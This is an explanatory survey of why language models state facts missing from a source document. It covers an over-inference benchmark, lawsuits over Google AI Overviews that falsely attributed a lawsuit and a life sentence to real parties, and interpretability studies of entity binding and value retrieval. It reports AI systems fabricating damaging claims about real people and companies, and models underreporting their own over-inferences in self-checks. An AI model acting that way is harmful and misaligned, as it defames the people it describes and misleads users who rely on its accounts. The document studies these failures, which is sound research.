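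Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes. A grounded claim repeats what the user said, and a reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further. A stereotype claim relies on what people of that job or group are supposedly like, and a fabricated claim has no basis in the evidence. The over-inference rate counts the last two:

$$\text{over-inference rate} = \frac{\text{stereotype claims} + \text{fabricated claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

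A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

The average rate was 41.6%. More capable models had lower rates, but not by much. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, at 35.1%, and the small Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 48.7%. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 38.5%, compared with 45.1% for GPT-4o mini, a much older and weaker model.

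The judge counted made-up details as over-inference even when the task could not be done without them, so these percentages are less alarming than they would be as error rates for questions about a document. A user who mentions a job, a hobby and a cat, then asks for a description of their apartment, has more or less asked the model to make things up. The rate was highest for that task, at 57.8%, and lowest for the birthday gift, at 27.0%, because a model can choose a gift based on a hobby the user has mentioned.

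The stereotype class is closest to a derived value. One model reasoned that a software engineer's apartment would probably have "a modern, functional design". The missing premise is a generalization about engineers. Stereotype claims averaged 10.5% of all claims, or about a quarter of the over-inferences. Most of the rest look more like pure invention. Recommendation letters, for instance, included praise for users' mentoring of junior colleagues because such letters usually do. Invention and inference are hard to separate, though, because a claim that the judge labelled "fabricated" may have come from an inference that does not appear in the text.

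The same models were far more careful when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer about a user and link each item to evidence. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a more lenient test than "over-inferred", so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it suggests that much of the problem comes from what the task seems to call for rather than from an inability to tell evidence from guesswork.

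The researchers also had each model check its own claims. Qwen3-8B labelled only 13.0% of its claims as over-inferences, although the judge found the highest rate in that model. Kimi-K2.5 labelled 58.2% of its claims as over-inferences, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer over-inferences tended to make more, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true relationship could be close to zero. Either way, a low self-reported rate is not a good reason for a developer to choose a model. Self-checks were more useful for identifying a given model's worst responses.

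In a small pilot with two fictional users, the models kept a written memory over eight rounds of conversation. By the end, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes per user. One was an "urban professional lifestyle", which stayed in memory even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models were instructed to keep earlier entries, which inflates the totals. Stored guesses are still dangerous because they become part of the text that the model answers from later. If a model added its guess that "the third plant will be in Hull" to a company's notes, those notes would support a later answer of "Hull".

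### Search summaries about real companies and people

Some of the best-documented cases involve AI Overviews, the summaries that a Google language model writes above ordinary search results, with links to web pages. The linked pages are roughly the source document. Court papers show which claims in an Overview were missing from the linked pages, but not how the model arrived at them, so the inferences described below are reconstructions from the output. Lawsuits also come from people harmed badly enough to sue, so they don't show how common such errors are.

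Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024, its staff found an Overview stating that the company was facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*. The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) goes through the four pages that the Overview cited for the lawsuit:

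| Cited page | Contents, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| Attorney general's publication, April 2022 | A lawsuit against ten solar-related parties, with no mention of Wolf River |
| KROC News article, April 2022 | Four solar sellers and three lenders in a lawsuit by the attorney general, with no mention of Wolf River |
| *Minnesota Star Tribune* article | Homeowners' complaints about hidden fees for solar power, but no state lawsuit against Wolf River |
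| Angie's List review | No state lawsuit against Wolf River |

If the model inferred the lawsuit from these pages, the argument would run:

1. The attorney general sued solar companies over deceptive sales.
2. Wolf River is a solar company in the same state.
3. The lawsuit covered the state's solar companies generally. *(Not in the cited pages.)*
4. So the attorney general sued Wolf River.

The lawsuit would then be a value transferred from the companies that the state actually sued. Other versions of the Overview fit this account. One dated the lawsuit to 2022, the year of the real one, and described Wolf River as a defendant "along with other solar companies". Another included it among "solar lending companies", although Wolf River does not lend money. The correct year and the mention of lending would be less likely if the model had invented the lawsuit from nothing.

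The wording of the search may have contributed to the error. The Overview answered a search for "wolf river electric lawsuit", a phrase that Google's autocomplete also suggested to users. The phrase presupposes a lawsuit, much as "Where will the third plant be?" presupposes that the text gives a location.

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* slightly overstates the gap between the Overview and its sources by reporting that none of them mentioned Wolf River. The complaint says this only of the attorney general's publication and the KROC article, and it describes another cited page, from the Better Business Bureau, as a review of Wolf River. The model may therefore have had text about Wolf River next to text about the lawsuit, which would make a transfer from one to the other easier to understand.

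Wolf River Electric alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of the Overviews, including one worth \$150,000. Google replied that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. However, PPC Land reports that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether the Overviews were defamatory.

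The second case concerns James Keene, who pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who was later convicted. In 2025, according to Keene's lawsuit, Overviews stated that Keene was serving life without parole, in one version for the murders of three women. The court's opinion, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), records that each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim.

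The obvious explanation is that the model moved details from Hall's part of the story to Keene's. Almost any account of the case mentions both men, one of them because of a murder investigation. But the court's summary of the facts does not give Hall's sentence or prison, so we cannot use it to confirm that these details were his. Unlike in the Norvale example, Keene had a sentence of his own, which the false one replaced.

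Two of the life-sentence Overviews answered a search for Keene's net worth. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from the legal news site Bot Mutiny, describes a third reply to that search. According to the complaint, Google answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". This is nearly an abstention, since it gives no figure, but its explanation for the missing figure is unhelpful and damaging.

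Google argued that readers could have checked the linked article. The judge was not persuaded, because citations make an Overview look like a summary of facts in the cited source, so many readers would see no need to check. In September 2026, the judge let most of the claim proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements had continued into late September. On 15 October, Bot Mutiny found no response from Google on record.

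A German court has held Google liable for false claims in Overviews. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, two Munich publishers had sued over text that falsely linked them to fraudulent schemes. The model could have transferred the link from companies that did run such schemes, but it could equally have invented it. In June, Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling* that Google would appeal.

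### Filling in a database record

The error can also occur when a model fills in a record instead of answering a question. OpenSanctions keeps a public database of sanctioned people and companies, which banks and investigators use to screen customers. It uses language models to turn press releases into records with set fields, such as name, date of birth and links to associates. A birthplace field works like a question about where the person was born, and a press release often doesn't contain the answer.

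OpenSanctions' *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* shows a record in which the model filled in a birth date, a birthplace and a relationship of type "Family", none of which the original text indicated. The model could have inferred "Family" from circumstantial evidence, perhaps because two people appeared in the same case or shared a surname. The exact birth date is harder to explain that way, and the model may have recalled it from memory or made it up. In another example, a news article did not name a suspect, but the model created a record with a placeholder for the name, despite an instruction in the prompt to leave out unnamed people.

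A wrong family link in such a database could make an innocent person look like a relative of a criminal. OpenSanctions gives no error rate. It describes most extractions as entirely or mostly correct, but some datasets have needed hundreds of corrections. Its analysts now check every model-extracted record against the original text before accepting it.

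## How does a model give one entity another entity's value?

The Norvale document links Hull to Harrow Civil. A model could wrongly assign Hull to the third plant through an error in binding, the internal link between an entity and its values. When looking up the plant's value, the model would retrieve Harrow Civil's, without any reasoning about where contractors build.

Most of what researchers know about binding comes from experiments on open models with very simple texts.

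### How a model looks up a value

A model turns each token of its prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give the standard description:

$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

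Here $\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the running vector at token $t$ when it reaches layer $\ell$. The MLP term is computed from that token's vector alone, and the attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. After a few layers, the vector at "Hull" can therefore hold more than the word itself, such as the fact that Harrow Civil is based there. The model uses the vector at the last token of the prompt to choose the first word of its answer.

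Attention works like a lookup. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a "query" vector $\mathbf{q}_t$ for the current token and a "key" vector $\mathbf{k}_s$ for each token $s$ it can look back to. The better the two match, the more information the head copies from token $s$ to token $t$:

$$\alpha_{t \to s} = \frac{e^{m_{ts}}}{\sum_u e^{m_{tu}}}, \qquad m_{ts} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_s}{\sqrt{d}},$$

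where $\alpha_{t \to s}$ is the share of attention that goes to token $s$, $m_{ts}$ measures how well the query matches that token's key, and $d$ is the length of the key vector. The sum covers all the tokens that the head can look back to. If a user asks where Harrow Civil has its base, the query at the end of the prompt should match the key at "Hull", and a head then copies "Hull" forward.

Information only moves forward through the text, so when the document comes before the question, the model has to label each value without information about what the user will ask. The labels must be good enough to distinguish Hull from Leeds later.

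A model can rely heavily on a few attention heads to find relevant text. *HeadMem* (2026) identified 16 heads in a Llama model that find the question's words in a long text. Switching them off cut the model's score on a retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4.

### Swapping vectors between two runs

Researchers use activation patching to find where a model stores a link. They run the model on two texts, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

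Suppose one text places Harrow Civil in Hull and another places it in York. A researcher runs the model on both texts and, at one layer, replaces the vector at "Hull" in the first run with the vector at "York" from the second. If the model now answers "York", the copied vector carried the location. If it still answers "Hull", the model either stored the location elsewhere or had already copied it forward by that layer.

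This is stronger evidence than finding that a vector contains some information, because a model may never use what its vectors contain.

### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that place two people in capital cities but name only the countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They asked which city one of the people lived in. They proposed that the model attaches an abstract tag, or binding ID, to both members of each pair, so Alice and France share one tag and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with Bob's tag.

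This account makes two predictions. The first, factorizability, is that each token's vectors hold its own content and its tag, so researchers can replace one item without disturbing the rest. If they replace the vectors at "France" with those from another text that has "Italy" in the same place, the model should put Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. LLaMA-30B behaved this way.

The second prediction, position independence, is that the match depends on the tag, not on the token's position in the text. Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position signals so that the two names appeared to trade places, and the answers hardly changed. Swapping the countries' apparent positions had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of the question.

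They also found that the tag behaves like a vector that the model adds to the content:

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country $a$ and $b(k)$ is the tag of pair $k$. It follows that adding and subtracting the right vectors should exchange two tags. When the researchers did this to the countries, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as the model gave each person the other's city. Exchanging the names' tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The text never changed in these experiments, so a crossed link is enough to produce something very like a transferred value.

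The tags also have to be far enough apart. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two tags close together in LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. A document with many similar entries might therefore cause errors if the model runs short of distinct tags.

### Three ways to retrieve a value

Experiments with two or three pairs suggested that models retrieve a value by its pair's position, such as "the second pair". In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this view on lists of up to 20 groups and found that it no longer held.

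Their method is easiest to follow with four pairs:

| Pair | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The correct answers are "tea" for the original text and "pie" for the second. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second run, just before the model retrieved its answer, and copied it into the original run. The new answer depends on what that vector contains:

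- **Positional mechanism:** The vector contains "pair 2". Pair 2 of the original text gives "jam".
- **Lexical mechanism:** The vector contains "Ann", the name in the question. Ann's pair in the original text gives "ale".
- **Reflexive mechanism:** The vector contains a pointer to the word "pie". The original text also contains that word, so the answer is "pie".

The model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions that give the value and ask for the entity. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector at "Tim" cannot include "tea", because "tea" comes later. For the question "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot find Tim by searching for a name labeled "tea". Instead, it copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", retrieves the pointer when it processes the question, and follows it back to "Tim".

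Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used ten tasks, though only two models did all ten. When the list had 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle. Many of the answers that matched none of the three mechanisms came from groups near the one the positional signal indicated, because the signal had become blurred and indicated a general area of the list more than a single group.

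The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The three mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and the $w$ terms are their strengths. The positional term is a bell curve whose width, $\sigma$, is largest for groups in the middle. The other two terms each support a single group.

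They fitted this formula to Gemma-2-2B and scored how closely its predicted probabilities matched the model's, where 1 means identical. The formula scored 0.95. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

These figures are not error rates, because the researchers built their pairs of texts to make the three mechanisms disagree. In an ordinary question, all three point to the same group. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated.

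### What this predicts for a long document

Suppose a report lists 20 Norvale sites, each with a contractor and a city, and a user asks for the city of the tenth site. All three mechanisms should point to entry 10. By the formula, its lead over entry 11 is

$$Y_{10} - Y_{11} = w_{\text{lex}} + w_{\text{ref}} + w_{\text{pos}}\left[\mathcal{N}(10 \mid 10, \sigma^2) - \mathcal{N}(11 \mid 10, \sigma^2)\right].$$

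For illustrative widths, the bracket is about 0.69 if $\sigma = 0.5$ but only 0.02 if $\sigma = 2$. In the middle of a list, then, position hardly distinguishes an entry from its neighbour, so the correct answer depends on the other two mechanisms. These could fail if several sites have similar names, or if the user writes "the northern site" where the report uses a name.

Transferred values should be more common when a document lists more entities, when the target is in the middle of the list, and when the target is next to another entry of the same kind. These predictions are extrapolated from artificial lists.

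The number of entities should matter more than the length of the document. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of a 20-group list, the results stayed close to those without padding. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. If a report scatters its sites over many pages, the early ones may be at greater risk than the middle ones.

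A model may also mix up neighbouring entities because of how it stores their traits. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that Qwen3-32B stores a character's traits on that character's own tokens and again on the next character's. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the vectors at Bob's tokens also record that Alice is tall. A model that mistook this copy of Alice's trait for Bob's own might call Bob tall.

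Their patching experiments make this route unlikely. Changing the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens had almost no effect on which character the model named as tall. The model used that copy for other purposes, such as identifying who came after Alice. If adjacent entries do cause transferred values, the blurred positional signal is the better explanation.

Some sentences force two links onto one word. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models text such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", then tested whether they could tell who prepares or consumes what. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models tested, usually got the combined version right too, so results from small open models may overstate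 the problem in the best current models.

### Tests beyond the simplest lists

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 small open models a slightly harder test in *Legible Failures*. Each model saw eight pairs of nouns and action words, followed by 64 random tokens, and had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 98%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 17%, and the one with 14 billion scored 98%.

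They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to identify the correct word. On questions the models got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight words. So a model sometimes still holds the right link when it gives the wrong answer. Pushing the internal vector towards the probe's choice raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, which suggests that at least some errors occur when the model retrieves a link it has stored correctly.

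This test does not measure transferred values directly. The models chose from 25 action words, only eight of which were in the prompt, and the accuracy figures do not show whether a wrong answer was another noun's word or one that never appeared in the prompt.

Tables offer a more realistic test because they contain many entities with the same kinds of value. *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables, found that in many lookup errors the model gave a plausible value from the correct column but the wrong row. These errors resemble transferred values, but the table also contains the correct value, so they are misreadings. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) likewise attributes wrong citations to similar rows and columns. Both findings fit the prediction about neighbouring entries, but a stricter test would check whether the wrong row is usually adjacent to the correct one.

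The evidence on position is mixed. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) measured how often models detected faulty rows that mattered to a question. A GPT model detected 43.9% of these rows when they were near the beginning of the table and 60.6% when they were near the end, and the other two models showed similar gaps. Position matters in this task, but detecting a fault is different from looking up a value, and better performance at the end than at the beginning does not show that performance is worst in the middle.

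Models also mix up entities when they act on a user's behalf. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), models always chose the right tool but sometimes used it on the wrong entity, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. Every model family tested made such errors. Some requests were truly ambiguous, so even a perfect lookup would not have prevented every error.

A method from research on images would also suit documents. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks a model about one of several similar objects and sorts the wrong answers by origin. A wrong colour counts as misbinding if another object in the group has it, and as a separate kind of hallucination if none does. For a report with 20 sites, the same method would show how many wrong cities belonged to another site and how far away that site was in the list.

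### When there is nothing to retrieve

In nearly all of these experiments, the text contains the answer. The Norvale document does not answer the question asked about it, so there is no correct link for the model to confuse with another. A binding error is therefore only one possible cause of "Hull". The model may instead have bound everything correctly and guessed from where the contractor is based.

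A few experiments come closer because they remove what the lookup needs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their patching test with a question about a person who was missing from the original text. If "Ann" becomes "Max" in the second text, the copied vector makes the model look for Max, who is not in the original. The lexical mechanism found no match, so Gemma-2-2B relied on the blurred positional signal. It answered with an item from the original text that was at or near the position Max had in the second text, and that item belonged to someone else.

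In a related test, the copied vector pointed to a food, such as "cod", that the original text never mentioned. The model did not answer "cod", because the word wasn't there to retrieve. When the researchers instead copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod", so the later layers did not block an answer that was absent from the text.

Feng and Steinhardt saw a different result. They replaced both a person and that person's country inside LLaMA-30B, then asked about the original person. The model gave roughly equal probability to all the capitals they measured. The failed lookup therefore led to a near-random choice, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that it led to a nearby item. Their patching may explain the difference, because the vector they copied also carried a position, and an ordinary question about a missing person might not.

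A failed lookup can also make a model abstain. Prakash and colleagues wrote stories in which one character fills a bottle with beer and another fills a cup with coffee. They told the model to answer "unknown" if a character had no belief about a container. When they asked about Bob, who was not in the story, Llama-3-70B answered "unknown". When they copied in the vectors for "Bob" from a version of the story that included him, the answer changed to "beer", so the abstention had depended on the lookup finding no match. The researchers chose models that were good at the task and analysed only questions the models answered correctly, so the result shows that a model can abstain this way but not how often it does.

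In all these cases the entity itself is missing, whereas the Norvale document mentions the third plant and leaves out only its location. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, offer a useful way to picture this. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found that the internal vectors for values form a rough grid, with one direction for the entity and another for the relation, such as "born in" or "lives in". For the Norvale text, the grid might look like this:

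| Entity | Location | Opening year | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plants | Leeds, Bradford | | |
| Third plant | *(empty)* | 2028 | Harrow Civil |
| Harrow Civil | Hull | | |

The question corresponds to an empty cell in the grid. Dai and colleagues found that relations with similar meanings lie close together, so "has its base in" may be near "will be in". One conjecture is that a lookup that reaches an empty cell returns the value in the closest filled cell, which could be "Hull", "Leeds" or "Bradford". Some of the texts Dai and colleagues used left cells empty, but for those texts they measured how well the grid positions of the existing values could be recovered, not what a model answers when asked for a missing value. Their texts were also synthetic.

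To help distinguish a binding slip from a guess, researchers could keep the layout of the Norvale text but change Harrow Civil from a contractor that will build the plant to an auditor that will check its accounts. An auditor's office is an even worse guide to a plant's location than a contractor's. If models answered "Hull" just as often, a binding slip would be the more likely cause. If they switched to "Leeds" or abstained, the contractor's role must have influenced the original answer.

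## How does a model arrive at a value that the document never mentions?

A faulty lookup can return "Hull" or "Leeds" but not "Yorkshire", because the Norvale document does not contain that word. A model has to combine the text with something it learned in training to give this derived value. No experiment has yet traced the whole process in a realistic document, but studies of its separate parts suggest several ways a model could arrive at "Yorkshire".

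### One irrelevant sentence

In the closest experiment, reported in *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave language models a single sentence of context before a statement to complete. Without the context, the answer to "The original language of A Secret was" was "French". After "Honda Civic, produced by Honda", it became "Japanese", although the added sentence mentions neither Japan nor any language.

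They explain the change in two steps:

1. The statement fixes the class of the answer, which here is a language.
2. The model picks a feature of something in the prompt that suits this class and combines the two. A Honda Civic has a type, a year and a country, among other features. The country suits a language, so "Japan" and "language" give "Japanese".

They call this class-based generalization. In the Norvale case, "The third plant will be in" calls for a place, and Leeds, Bradford and Hull share the feature of being in Yorkshire. Neither step needs a premise about where companies build. That premise would justify the answer "Yorkshire", but a model could reach the answer without anything that corresponds to the premise.

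Cheng and colleagues tested about 27,600 statements covering 39 types of relation, such as a work's language or an island's continent. They paired each statement with about 3,900 unrelated sentences, which gave 106 million prompts:

| Model | Correct without the added sentence | Correct with it | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.2% | 43.1% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
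| Pythia 6.9B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 57.1% |

Most of the effect does not show up in accuracy. For Llama-3, 11.5% of all answers went from right to wrong and 7.4% from wrong to right. About half of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

Any extra text can change a model's answer, so a changed answer may not reflect what the added sentence is about. To check this, Cheng and colleagues annotated by hand 500 of the words that were among the model's top three choices with the added sentence but not among its top ten without it. They could trace 81.6% of these words to a feature of the added sentence. 84.4% belonged to the class the statement called for, and 71.0% met both conditions. "South Korea", for example, could be traced to a feature of the added sentence, but the statement called for a continent.

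The 71% is not the share of all answers that fit the account. The sample contained only words that the added sentence had brought up, and some were the model's second or third choice. Such a word was Llama-3's top answer in about 25% of prompts. If 71% of those also fit the account, the overall share is

$$0.25 \times 0.71 \approx 0.18,$$

or a little under one prompt in five. Size made almost no difference, since words of this kind were also the top answer in about 24% of prompts for Llama-3 70B.

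### Two competing pathways

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the two steps inside the models. At each layer, they checked which word the vector at the last token would produce if the model stopped there. For one prompt about a Honda and a work called *Tow Truck Pluck*, the leading word in Llama-3 8B was mostly "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and became "Japanese" only in the final layer. Class words such as "languages" rose in much the same way without the added sentence, which supports the claim that the question alone determines the class.

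The researchers used a form of activation patching and found two pathways that carry information to the last token. One starts from the subject of the question, such as *A Secret*, and the other from the added sentence. Both were active whichever answer the model gave, and the stronger one determined the output.

They tested this by blocking attention in Llama-3. In 1,000 prompts where the added sentence had determined the answer, they prevented the last token from attending to that sentence at layers 17 and 24. The average probability of the sentence-based answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, while that of the question-based answer rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. The output switched to a question-based answer in 465 prompts but still matched the added sentence in 407. In another 1,000 prompts, where the question had determined the answer, they blocked attention to the question instead, which switched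 the output in 225. The pathways therefore affect the output, but these two layers do not carry all of the influence.

In these tests, the pathway from the question could usually supply a remembered answer. Norvale is invented, so the model has no answer to remember, and little might compete with the pathway from the context.

Cheng and colleagues also noticed that models tend to copy a word of the right class if the context contains one. After a sentence giving Dominique Sanda's mother tongue as French, a model gave "French" as the original language of *Puss in Boots*. "French" resembles a transferred value, while "Japanese" resembles a derived one. So a model should more often answer "Where will the third plant be?" with "Leeds" or "Hull", which it can copy, and "In which county will the third plant be?" with "Yorkshire", because the document names no county.

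These rates are weak evidence of how today's assistants behave. Cheng and colleagues used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or decline questions. They also restricted the output to words that begin with a capital letter, which made the models more likely to name something. The sentences they added were unrelated to the question, whereas a contractor's location might seem relevant to where a plant will be. The experiment shows that a model can arrive at a derived value this way, but not how often it does so when instructed to answer from a document.

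### Recalling a fact in two steps

To infer Yorkshire from Hull, a model has to recall that Hull is in Yorkshire. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of recall inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized that answer or combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

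The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of simpler units, many of which become active for one recognizable idea, such as Texas. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which units influenced which others for this prompt. In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and units for "capital" activated units that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-city units led to "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that did not depend on these steps.

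The graph describes an approximate copy of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the Texas units weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas activity with California activity from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not explain.

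The step from Hull to Yorkshire corresponds to the step from Dallas to Texas, but the Dallas prompt itself asks about the state that contains Dallas, while the Norvale question does not mention Hull. A model would have to go from the third plant to Harrow Civil, then to Hull, then to Yorkshire, and then treat the contractor's county as the plant's. Two-step recall can explain how the word "Yorkshire" becomes available, but not why the model treats it as the plant's location.

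How far the Dallas result generalizes is also uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. A whole contract or report would take far longer.

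Small models are much worse at combining facts that the prompt supplies. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three statements that each give a person's birth year, three statements that each say two people were born in the same year, and a question that requires combining one of each. The models had to give the year immediately, without naming the intermediate person. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. When the text stated the year directly, every model scored at least 99.1%.

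A small model that answers immediately probably can't follow the full chain from the third plant to Yorkshire. The largest commercial models may do better, and a model that writes a reasoning trace can handle one link at a time. Class-based generalization is easier than following the chain, because the model only has to recognize that the places in the text are in Yorkshire, without working out how any of them relates to the plant.

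### What the model already believes

With a real company, a model may remember something about the answer itself as well as general geography. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* measured how such memories affect judgments about inference. Models saw a premise and a conclusion and had to decide whether the conclusion followed. One premise was that George Bush was the governor of Texas, and the conclusion was that Bush is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the premise with a random one about the same person and place, such as that Bush resided in Texas, so that the conclusion was still true but no longer followed from the premise.

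The researchers also asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, and used the reply to estimate whether the conclusion was attested, meaning that the training text had stated it in some form. The models were about twice as likely to accept a false inference when the conclusion was attested (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for a third, unnamed model). The researchers call this attestation bias.

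These models are several generations old, and they were judging a conclusion someone else had written. The bias could still matter when a model produces its own answer. A model that associates a company with Yorkshire may accept a weak inference that the company's next plant will be there, because the conclusion fits that association.

A remembered fact can even replace what the document states. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, give the example of a student's essay that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarize the essay might write that Confucius was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. This is true but misreports the essay, and a teacher who read only the summary would miss the student's mistake. Li and colleagues call this harmful factuality hallucination.

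To measure how often models restore the original name, researchers replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with similar but wrong ones, such as "Bohr" for "Einstein", and had models summarize the altered texts. GPT-4o restored the original name in just over 5% of cases, about twice the rate of the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's rate was 11.81% for names in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% for names in the last quarter. Part of that gap may arise because summaries leave out many later names. Instructing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved their rates.

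Havaldar and Santus found a matching trend. When they put one company's facts under another company's name, larger models copied the false facts less often. Both results make sense if larger models have stronger memories that compete with the text. Relying on memory helps when the text is wrong and the user wants the truth, but it hurts when the user wants to know what the text states.

Harmful factuality hallucination differs from the error in the Norvale example because the altered texts did contain a value. But if a model's memory can displace a value that the document states, it can presumably also supply one that the document omits. The result would be hard to recognize as an error, because the remembered value might well be true.

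### Familiar associations

Models can also make mistakes when they have all the facts they need. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. When models had only the two names to choose from, their error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

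Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, answered both of these questions correctly for 76.34% of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those cases. So it often failed to use facts it could recall when asked directly. When they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%.

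Their explanation is that a common association from training, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can outweigh the detail that should decide the answer. In simplified form, they derive

$$\frac{P(y_s)}{P(y_c)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_c} \times \frac{P(y_s \mid s)}{P(y_c \mid c)}.$$

Here $y_s$ is the answer that the familiar association $s$ suggests, and $y_c$ is the correct answer, which depends on a rarer association $c$. The $\pi$ terms measure how common each association is in the training text. The last ratio compares how strongly each association, once active, leads to its answer. If the familiar association is common enough, the wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one.

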